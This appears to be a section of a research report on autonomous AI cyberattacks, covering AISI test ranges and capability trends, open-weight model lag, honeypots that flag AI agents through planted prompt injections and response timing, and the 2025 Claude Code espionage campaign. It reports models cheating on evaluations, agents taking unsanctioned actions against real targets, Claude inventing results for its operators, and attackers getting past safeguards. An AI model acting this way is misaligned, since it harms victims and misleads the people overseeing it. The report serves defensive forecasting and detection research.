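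With only ten attempts, three complete runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the early one, but these counts alone do not establish it. Stronger evidence comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The early version got stuck in the office part of that network and never finished, whereas the newer one finished in three of ten attempts.

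The closest comparison for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview released in June 2026, is a set of end-to-end attack tasks from the security firm Irregular. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 made a modest gain over Mythos Preview, which had itself been a large jump.

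As of late November, AISI's blog listed no newer result for "The Last Ones". In October, Irregular tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in some multistage attacks and broke its instructions in separate tests. AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so a high score is convincing only if someone has read the record of how the model got it.

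### What the ranges leave out

The test ranges have no defenders watching the network and no software that blocks suspicious behaviour. The tests don't penalise an agent for actions that would set off alarms, so it can keep trying until something works. The designers also built in a path to the final goal, which a real company's network may not have.

Even weak monitoring adds up over a long attack. If a network had a 5% chance of catching the agent at each of the 32 steps, the agent would get through all of them unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95^32). An agent that finishes 30% of the time on the undefended range would then succeed about 6% of the time. The 5% is invented, and the calculation treats alarms as independent of one another, which real alarms are not.

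AISI judged Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute is now building ranges with active monitoring and incident response. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

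Some omissions make the tests underestimate attackers. AISI found that scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and an attacker can pay for more. RAND's researchers saw one model build on the progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Real networks sometimes contain leftovers from earlier break-ins, which a range lacks. A human attacker can also step in when the agent gets stuck. People did this in the Claude Code espionage campaign of September 2025, seven months before any model finished the range alone.

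Laboratory tests are not always isolated from the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes range tests in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

### The length of hacking task that models can complete

To measure the trend, AISI uses a larger set of short, self-contained hacking tasks and asks how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

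*horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)*

Here *d* is the doubling time, which AISI estimated at 8 months in November 2025. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, which means growth of about 5.9 times a year instead of 2.8. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that leaving out any single model gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, and AISI could not say whether they had started a faster one.

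That narrow range understates the uncertainty. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Experts estimated, rather than measured, the length of more than half of all the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so the set is too easy to show where its limit lies. A separate study by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. In both studies, the horizon doubles in about half a year or less.

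Extrapolating the trend would still have put the first complete range run in early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026. Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours is a 75-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that takes 29 months from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025.

Part of the gap comes from the jump in ability, but much of it comes from differences in how the two tests were run and scored. The horizon requires an 80% success rate on a small token budget, whereas the range run had 40 times as many tokens and counted a milestone as reached if one attempt in ten succeeded. An attacker's situation is usually closer to the range run, because a criminal who can easily retry doesn't need 80% reliability.

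### How the ability reaches everyone else

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave trusted defenders access so they could find and fix flaws first. OpenAI also restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities through an access programme. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* noted that open-weight models had not yet reached that level.

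Such restrictions last only until another developer builds a comparable model and publishes its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer cannot ban users or withdraw a model once its weights are public. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved quickly from restricted access to open weights. On August 14, 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access to it, in controlled environments. By mid-September, CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64%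 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in justifying its own caution, but CAISI too rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes far more memory than a home computer has, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Attackers can rent suitable machines cheaply, though. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. At GLM-5.2's price, a model that finished one run in ten would cost about $460 per completed attack, which is less than most experts would charge for 20 hours of work.

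### How far open-weight models trail

On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the delay using the Cyber ECI, an index that puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. Epoch AI built the index in June from about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's ranges. It first converted each result to a percentage, so an average of 22 steps out of 32, for example, becomes 69%. It also adjusted for tasks that no model could solve, such as flaws that cannot give an attacker full control.

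The index adapts Epoch AI's general method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))*

The slope *s* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Using the resulting abilities, Lee and Barry found that the best closed models had reached the level of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, six to seven months earlier.

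Other estimates are a little shorter. In July, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's results.

The lag also depends on the test. Z.ai advertised that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of the leading American models. Epoch AI considers that benchmark nearly saturated because the best models all score close to the maximum, so a lead on it means little. Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model builds an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, so the lag for an entire intrusion could be different.

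### Adding the lag to the first complete run

The simplest forecast assumes that attackers will run large autonomous campaigns once an open-weight model matches the first model to finish the range:

*April 2026 + 6 to 7 months = October to November 2026*

The first large campaign run by agents, the PaperCut attacks, took place in August and September 2026. It started about four months after the range run and two to three months before the forecast date.

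Nobody could have made this exact forecast in April, because Lee and Barry published their figure after the campaign. The public figure at the time was Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, that open models trailed by around three months on general abilities, which would have given July. AISI's unpublished range of 6 to 10 months would have given October 2026 to February 2027, and the 4 to 7 months it published in July gives August to November. Because reasonable lags give dates up to seven months apart, defenders could use such a forecast to decide to prepare this year, but not to choose the month.

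Kimi K3 finished the range in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview. By that measure, the lag for open-weight models was half what Lee and Barry's figure implies. But Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3. The average is a steadier measure because a single complete run depends partly on luck.

The size of Mythos Preview's advance suggests a longer delay. Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had kept improving at their usual pace, they would have needed correspondingly longer to match it, possibly until well into 2027. AISI similarly warned in July that the narrow gap it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

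### Why known flaws let attackers start early

The calculation assumes that an attacker needs a model able to finish all 32 steps. An attacker who uses a known flaw can often succeed with a much less capable model. The flaw gives the attacker a way in, and an unpatched machine is probably also poorly monitored. If the valuable data are on that machine, most of the later steps are unnecessary. JADEPUFFER, which entered through a known flaw, became public in July, before both the forecast date and the PaperCut campaign.

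Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the attack on the company network once, although it failed to write the hardest exploits. Given 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, it never produced an exploit that let it run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Defenders who waited for open-weight models to master the hardest exploits would have missed Kimi K3's ability to break into a network.

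Open-weight models can now also turn a published fix into an attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in the code of its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model compared the code before and after the fixes and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who can do this doesn't need a model that discovers flaws by itself, which is the ability Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders first.

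The number of targets matters at least as much. An agent that succeeds against 2% of weakly defended machines would have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of failing all ten attempts in a laboratory test, and testers would then probably record that it cannot complete the attack. Against 1,000 such machines, it would break into about 20. Small tests therefore often miss low success rates that are enough for a criminal with many possible victims.

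For campaigns of this kind, it may be better to count the delay from an earlier milestone. Opus 4.6 averaged half of the range's steps in February 2026, and six to seven months later is August to September, when the PaperCut attacks happened. The match is weak evidence, because anyone who already knows the attack dates can find a milestone that fits. It would be stronger evidence if the same rule, fixed in advance, also predicted the next campaign.

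## Honeypots built to catch AI attackers

Honeypots are decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. They can provide evidence of AI attacks on real systems as they happen, whereas laboratory tests only measure what a model can do. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any visitor is suspicious. But it is hard to tell which visitors are AI agents, because scripts produce most of the attack traffic on the open internet and people produce some of the rest.

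### Palisade Research's decoy server

The best-known attempt began in October 2024 at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe modifying Cowrie, an open-source decoy that imitates a server accepting remote logins through SSH, a standard way to control a distant machine with typed commands. They ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries and gave it domain names that suggested government defence work. They also had it listed in Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines that attackers use to find targets.

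The server contains text meant for language models. A visitor who logs in sees a message asking an "LLM" to run a meaningless command before continuing with its task. Some files and the output of common commands contain similar requests, one of which requires the surname of the first US president. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and may follow instructions that appear in the data. If a visitor complies, the server sends prompts designed to extract the operator's original instructions, such as a request for a poem about the visitor's purpose there. Reworr and Volkov put this step last because it had succeeded less often in their tests.

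The researchers also measure how quickly the visitor responds, because a person needs time to read an unexpected request, work out an answer and type it. The researchers' own agents, built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, usually replied within about 1.5 seconds. The second version of the paper uses a limit of 1.7 seconds.

The project tests both whether visitors follow planted text and how fast they respond, because neither test is enough alone. Scripts usually fail the first test because they mostly run a fixed list of commands regardless of the server's replies, but a curious person can pass it. Speed separates machines from people but not agents from scripts, since about 96% of all interactions with the decoy took less than 1.5 seconds. The project therefore calls a visitor that follows the planted text a "potential" agent, and one that also responds quickly a "confirmed" agent. One visitor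 that passed both tests replied in 1.6 seconds on average. A different visitor followed the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which is more typical of a person, although a slow agent could have done the same.

A "confirmed" visitor, one that passes both tests, was only probably a language model, though it did act faster than a person could have approved the step. The tests don't reveal who was running it or why, and a security researcher trying out an agent would also pass. A confirmed visit is not an autonomous cyber operation as this report uses the term, because the decoy's owner wants the attack. It is evidence that somebody has run an agent against strangers' machines, and that the agent may have visited other machines too.

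Failing the speed test does little to rule out an AI agent. Models that reason at length before acting may need more than 1.7 seconds, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for IAPS, point out that attackers can slow an agent down on purpose.

### The counts

Palisade Research's public *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard shows running totals, so there is almost no disclosure delay. Dropzone AI, a security vendor, recorded intermediate totals sometime in 2025, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest available totals.

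| Reading | Attempts | Potential agents | Of these, confirmed | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper, October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | not reported | 7.4 |
| Second version, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Dropzone AI, 2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Dashboard, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Mittelsteadt and colleagues, early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 | 0.7 |

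Eight potential agents in 8.13 million attempts is about one per million, but a count of eight could easily have been five or twelve by chance. If flags arrive independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

*P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!*

Here *λ* is the expected number of flags. The 95% interval runs from 3.45, the *λ* that would produce eight or more flags 2.5% of the time, to 15.76, the *λ* that would produce eight or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 8.13 million attempts gives about 0.4 to 1.9 flags per million attempts.

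The real data do not fit either assumption well. At the rate in the first version of the paper, the next 7.3 million attempts would have produced roughly 54 more flags, but they produced two. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents became rarer, because the number of attempts depends mostly on how active the scripts are. By December 2025, the ten busiest addresses had made a total of 807,857 attempts, almost as many as the whole first version of the paper covers. Another very active script would lower the number of flags per attempt even if the same number of agents visited, so flags per month would be a better measure.

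The 14 potential agents on the December dashboard came from seven addresses, and ten of them came from three addresses, so the flags were not independent. Treating all 14 as separate gives an interval of 0.5 to 1.4 per million, while counting each address once gives 0.2 to 0.9. Each of the three confirmed agents came from an address that triggered the test only once, and none of the addresses that triggered it repeatedly passed the speed test.

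### How false alarms could explain all eight

If the planted-text test wrongly flags one ordinary attempt in a million, it would produce about eight false alarms on average in 8.13 million attempts, so all eight potential agents could be mistakes. A crude script might cause a false alarm by trying anything in the server's output that looks like a command.

Even if none of the eight was a real agent, the data set an upper limit on how common agents were. If *λ* real agents are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3.0. Three agents in 8.13 million attempts is 0.37 per million, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one genuine detection. With 21 million attempts, the limit falls to 0.14 per million.

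This ceiling applies only to agents that the test can catch. If a share *s* of visiting agents follow planted text, the ceiling for all agents is

*3.0 / (8.13 million × s)*

With *s* at 10%, it rises to 3.7 per million. If no agent follows planted text, there is no ceiling at all.

To show with 95% confidence that the test raises a false alarm less than once in ten million attempts, a tester would need about 30 million attempts known to involve no AI, with no false alarms among them. Nobody can verify that so much internet traffic is free of AI. Transcripts of individual sessions are therefore better evidence than the total, particularly where a visitor answered a question that needed some general knowledge.

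### Forged signs of AI

False alarms can also be deliberate. In August 2026, GreyNoise (2026), a company that records scanning across the internet, reported scanners posing as 13 web crawlers from eight companies. Crawlers are programs that automatically collect web pages, and AI companies use them to gather text. A crawler gives its name in a line of every request, but any sender can write any name there. The forged line for Anthropic's ClaudeBot was identical to the real one.

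GreyNoise examined six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Requests using all six came from the same 824 addresses between July 28 and August 23, and none of those addresses fell within the ranges that the four companies publish for their crawlers. The requests also shared a fingerprint, a pattern that identifies the software sending them. Over 90 days that fingerprint appeared under more than 1,500 names, mostly those of ordinary browsers. One of the six names, Google-Extended, is a label that website owners put in a settings file to keep their pages out of AI training. No real crawler identifies itself by that name, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were forgeries.

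The scanners' behaviour also showed that their names were false. They requested files containing passwords and cloud access keys, and under the six names they never requested robots.txt, the file that lists a website's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file and never requested a password file.

The visitors probably used AI crawlers' names because many websites let known crawlers through without checking their IP addresses. An analyst who measured AI activity by name would have attributed hundreds of thousands of visits that month to AI companies' software, although they came from ordinary credential hunters. The names are even weaker evidence of whether an agent was choosing the steps.

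A response to planted text is only slightly harder to fake than a name. Reworr and Volkov printed examples of their planted messages, so anyone could write a script that gives the expected answers within a second. Attackers have already fed false data to honeypots for other purposes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers planted the web domains of legitimate security companies in research honeypots, which led other defenders to block those companies.

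### Agents that recognise planted text

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of nearly the same trick on newer models. Agents running on five models attacked a decoy containing a planted message that asked them to report which model they were. In 30 runs, no agent gave its true name. Every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs the researchers could assess, the agent called the machine a trap because of it. The agents kept attacking, but they told their operators what they had found, and one recommended flagging the server as a trap in case other agents came across it.

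Palisade's test might still catch some of these agents. They sent an empty message or a false name to the reporting address 27 times, and Palisade needs only a reaction, not an honest answer. Running a meaningless command is also a smaller request than revealing an identity. Still, the share of agents that planted text can catch has probably fallen since 2024, which would raise the upper limit on how many go undetected.

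Some agents can avoid decoys before reading any planted text. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when given a list of telltale signs, compared with 19% without the list. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that human testers fell for decoys about 37% of the time in a study by the security company Horizon3.ai.

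### Tests that do not depend on obedience

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that require visitors to provide information as a normal part of using the service. One imitates a server that holds passwords and keys for a set of substations. To connect, a visitor must name the model it runs on, and to get the passwords it must write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. The researchers compare the wording with samples from known models. When they tested this decoy directly against planted text, it obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs.

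Across 15 models and two such decoys, the stated name and the writing style together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. In about a third of runs, the agent gave at least one false name without being told to lie, most often that of a retired model. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

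Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. It holds a request open for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up, since each harness has its own time limit. It also leaks passwords in several formats to see which ones the harness hides from the model. The researchers used the results to identify the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

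These figures measure something different from Palisade's. Every attacker in the experiments was an agent, so they show how well a defender can tell agents apart, not how often a script or a person would be mistaken for one. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one that the researchers attributed to a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own harness, but they describe such findings as sparse.

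*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) is mainly about defending systems against agents, not counting them. Its methods include special characters that models process differently from human readers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that honeypots could use these characters to distinguish models from people, but caution that most methods of this kind lack testing against advanced agents that try to avoid detection.

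A more aggressive option is to attack the agent. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec built for ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent that criminals also use. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's working environment in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight. A defender with code running there has almost conclusive evidence that the visitor is ARTEX, but the method would miss every other agent. Pasquini and colleagues note that techniques that run code on an attacker's machine can count as hacking back, so many defenders could not use them.

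### Attackers who never reach a decoy

All these tests require the attacker to visit a honeypot. Most scanners work through IPv4, which has roughly 3.7 billion usable addresses. An agent that attacked a million of them at random would have about a 0.3% chance of hitting one of Palisade's ten honeypots. Scripts hit the honeypots constantly only because they scan every address.

Attackers who choose their victims are even less likely to reach a honeypot. The espionage campaign of September 2025 targeted around thirty organisations, and its operators had no reason to try an unknown SSH server. JADEPUFFER entered through Langflow, a product that Palisade's decoy does not imitate. Wider sensor networks are better at detecting attackers who target one product everywhere, and GreyNoise tracked part of the PaperCut campaign this way.

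Cost also keeps agents away from decoys. Each step an agent takes uses paid model time, so a sensible attacker would scan with a free script and start the agent only on machines that hold something valuable. A decoy with nothing to steal would then record only the script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest baiting decoys with things attackers want, such as computing power, cloud passwords or apparent industrial controls. They add that a decoy that looks too easy to break into may arouse suspicion.

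### Web decoys and decoy AI servers

Other researchers have since tried different bait, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers. They used Beelzebub, open-source software for building honeypots, to serve web pages containing planted instructions and fake passwords. Within hours, one visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The visitor picked the fake passwords out of comments in the page's code, switched between tools and changed strategy partway through. This looks like an agent, but a skilled person with a few scripts could do much the same. The requests averaged about 20 seconds apart but came in bursts, so the average alone would not distinguish an agent from a person.

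Several companies have set up decoys that look like AI servers, which attract attackers because they offer free use of a model and often hold passwords for other systems. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys that imitated Langflow, Flowise (another tool for building AI applications) and several other products. Attackers took over servers that connect models to outside tools, stole passwords from memory and planted instructions for any model that might read them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that some attackers mined cryptocurrency. An earlier GreyNoise decoy recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*.

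These totals count attacks on AI systems, and scripts could have carried out nearly all of those attacks. Adding the totals to Palisade's flags would make AI agents seem thousands of times more common than the evidence supports.

A different advantage of decoy AI servers is that they receive attackers' instructions, which normally only a model's developer sees. In October 2026, the security firm Sekoia reported that an intruder had stolen the passwords on its decoy Flowise server and then tried to use the server's AI agent as a hacking assistant, giving it the results of real reconnaissance. The intruder's requests suggest that a person was taking advice from a model.

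Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts recorded by the company's worldwide network of decoys. It also found attackers using hijacked AI servers to run autonomous hacking agents against other people's live systems. A decoy that supplies an agent's model can record the steps the agent chooses against a real victim, even if the agent never attacks the decoy. Such a record is much stronger evidence than a reply to planted text, but it is a coincident indicator rather than a leading one.

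### Whether the counts rose before the first campaigns

Of these counts of suspected agents, only Palisade's began well before the Claude Code espionage campaign of September 2025. Its confirmed total rose from one to three during 2025, possibly before the campaign, but two more visits from unrelated addresses are too few to establish a trend.

The number of potential agents rose from nine to 14 between Dropzone AI's reading and December 2025. At the earlier rate, the 4.2 million attempts in between would have produced about three more, and an increase of five or more would happen by chance about one time in five. Repeat visits from the same address make the increase even less remarkable.

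The decoy was also too small to detect a modest rise in agents. It flagged about one visitor a month in its first 14 months. At that rate, four or more flags would occur by chance in only about 2% of months, so suppose an analyst treats four as the threshold for an alarm. If agents then became twice as common, the chance of an alarm in any given month would be only 14%. If they became ten times as common, it would be 99%.

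No such surge appeared. Between December 2025 and the early 2026 reading, the decoy received more than four million further attempts and produced no flags, when about four would have been normal. JADEPUFFER followed within months, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) reported it on July 6. The lack of flags may have been luck, or newer agents may have stopped responding to planted text. Anyone relying on this count would have had no warning of either campaign and might have concluded by early 2026 that the danger was receding.

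## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, an automated monitoring system at Anthropic flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. They attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group they named GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's full report, presents the campaign as the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

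The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and tracked the results. The copies used ordinary hacking tools, which the group had connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

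### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Entered the targets and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Gave general direction and reviewed the results |
| Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to a real break-in |
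| Stealing passwords and moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys, and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

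Anthropic also estimated how long two parts of the work took. Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing and sorting the contents of a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. At two to ten minutes per target, one operator could review the findings and approve attacks on thirty targets in one to five hours, which fits within a working day.

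Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that people stepped in only at "a few critical chokepoints". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing a target's defences until a person had reviewed its reconnaissance. These accounts are compatible because the approvals were few but every intrusion had to pass them. Claude chose and carried out long runs of steps by itself between approvals, so the campaign was a supervised autonomous cyber operation.

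Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal put the number at up to four, which would be about 13% of the targets. The US government was not among the victims, although Anthropic would not say whether it had been a target. CyberScoop's opening wrongly said that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which was the number it had targeted. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain the failures, so outsiders cannot tell how often Claude made a mistake, defenders stopped it, or an operator decided not to continue.

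Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave more detail about one successful intrusion. It reports that Claude entered through a public web server, collected keys inside the victim's cloud systems and used them to move further in. Claude changed its approach when it encountered unexpected equipment, and packed up tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. The November report had listed a download among Claude's autonomous actions in its database example, so the two accounts may describe different victims or different stages of the same theft.

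Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Part of the obstacle is easy to remove, because software can test a password by trying to log in with it. No comparable test can show whether a stolen document is a real secret, so an espionage operation needs a human reader more than a criminal who only wants to sell access does.

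### What the 80–90% figure counts

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but the company has applied that figure to different quantities. In the November report, it refers to "tactical operations", and people account for the other 10–20% "of total effort". Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress that December. In the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham's written statement applies the figure to the campaign's tasks, and the oral statement applies it to work that people previously had to do. Anthropic has not published the count behind any of these versions.

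Anthropic's example of a break-in shows that the choice matters a good deal. The example lists five tasks for Claude, made up of 14 smaller steps, and two actions for the operator (reviewing the findings and approving the attack).

| What is counted | Claude | Operator | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Steps within the tasks | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Time, shorter estimates | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 97% |
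| Time, longer estimates | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 96% |

Counting every request that Claude sent to a tool would probably put the share above 99%. The published range is therefore one of several plausible answers, and comparing it with another company's percentage would be meaningless unless both companies counted the same thing.

All these measures give an approval the same weight as any other action, or less if it takes little time. Suppose an intrusion consists of 500 actions by Claude and three approvals by a person: one to break in, one to use the stolen passwords and one to take the data. The person performed 0.6% of the actions but could have ended the intrusion by withholding any one approval. The AI's share can therefore be very high even when people make every important decision, which is close to how Anthropic describes the campaign.

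The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. How much it matters depends on how often the attackers reuse the framework. As an invented example, suppose a team spent 600 hours building one. If they used it against 30 targets, building it would take 20 hours of human work per target, far more than all the approvals. With 3,000 targets, it would take 12 minutes each. A framework that attackers can download ready-made would therefore reduce the human contribution much more than a slightly better model would.

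For a forecaster, the estimate of how much labour the attackers saved is more useful, because it bears directly on the shortage of skilled operators. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator did work that would have taken a team of ten, a saving of about 90%. Anthropic has not explained how it reached this number either.

Anthropic cited the campaign's pace, which peaked at several operations per second, as evidence that Claude was acting by itself. That speed rules out a person typing, but not an ordinary script. What Claude wrote between requests would be much better evidence, but Anthropic has published only summaries of it.

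### The dispute over the report

Security researchers first complained about the missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a UK-based researcher, wrote the day after publication that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that other defenders can search for in their logs. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, made the same complaint and said the paper "smells like bullshit". Other companies had published such indicators, including the security firm Volexity, which released them a month earlier with its report on China-linked hackers who used language models.

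Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners but does not let anyone else check the claims. Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics implied, because nobody can tell from a network address whether a model chose the steps. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, asked for more relevant evidence, including prompts, failures and how often people had to intervene. Guru and colleagues later described some of what happened but did not supply the prompts.

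Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had already described the tools in its report as standard open-source software, and argued that the novelty lay in how the framework coordinated them. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace took a similar view in SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, saying that the campaign was not fully autonomous but showed attackers using AI to orchestrate and scale familiar techniques. Easterly's objection is harder to answer, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks Claude sped up and which ones standard tools would have done just as quickly. Scanning a network doesn't require a language model. Adapting to unexpected equipment and sorting stolen documents by value are more likely to be new, but the public has only Anthropic's account of them.

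Some critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief claimed a Claude model could find complex flaws in source code, and an outside researcher showed that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Anthropic does gain from a reputation for building powerful models, and a story in which attackers choose its product adds to that reputation. But Anthropic also admits in its report that the attackers got past its safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude made things up. Graham also repeated the main claims to Congress, where a deliberate falsehood carries legal risk. It is therefore very unlikely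 that Anthropic wholly invented the campaign, but harder to rule out that it exaggerated how independently Claude worked.

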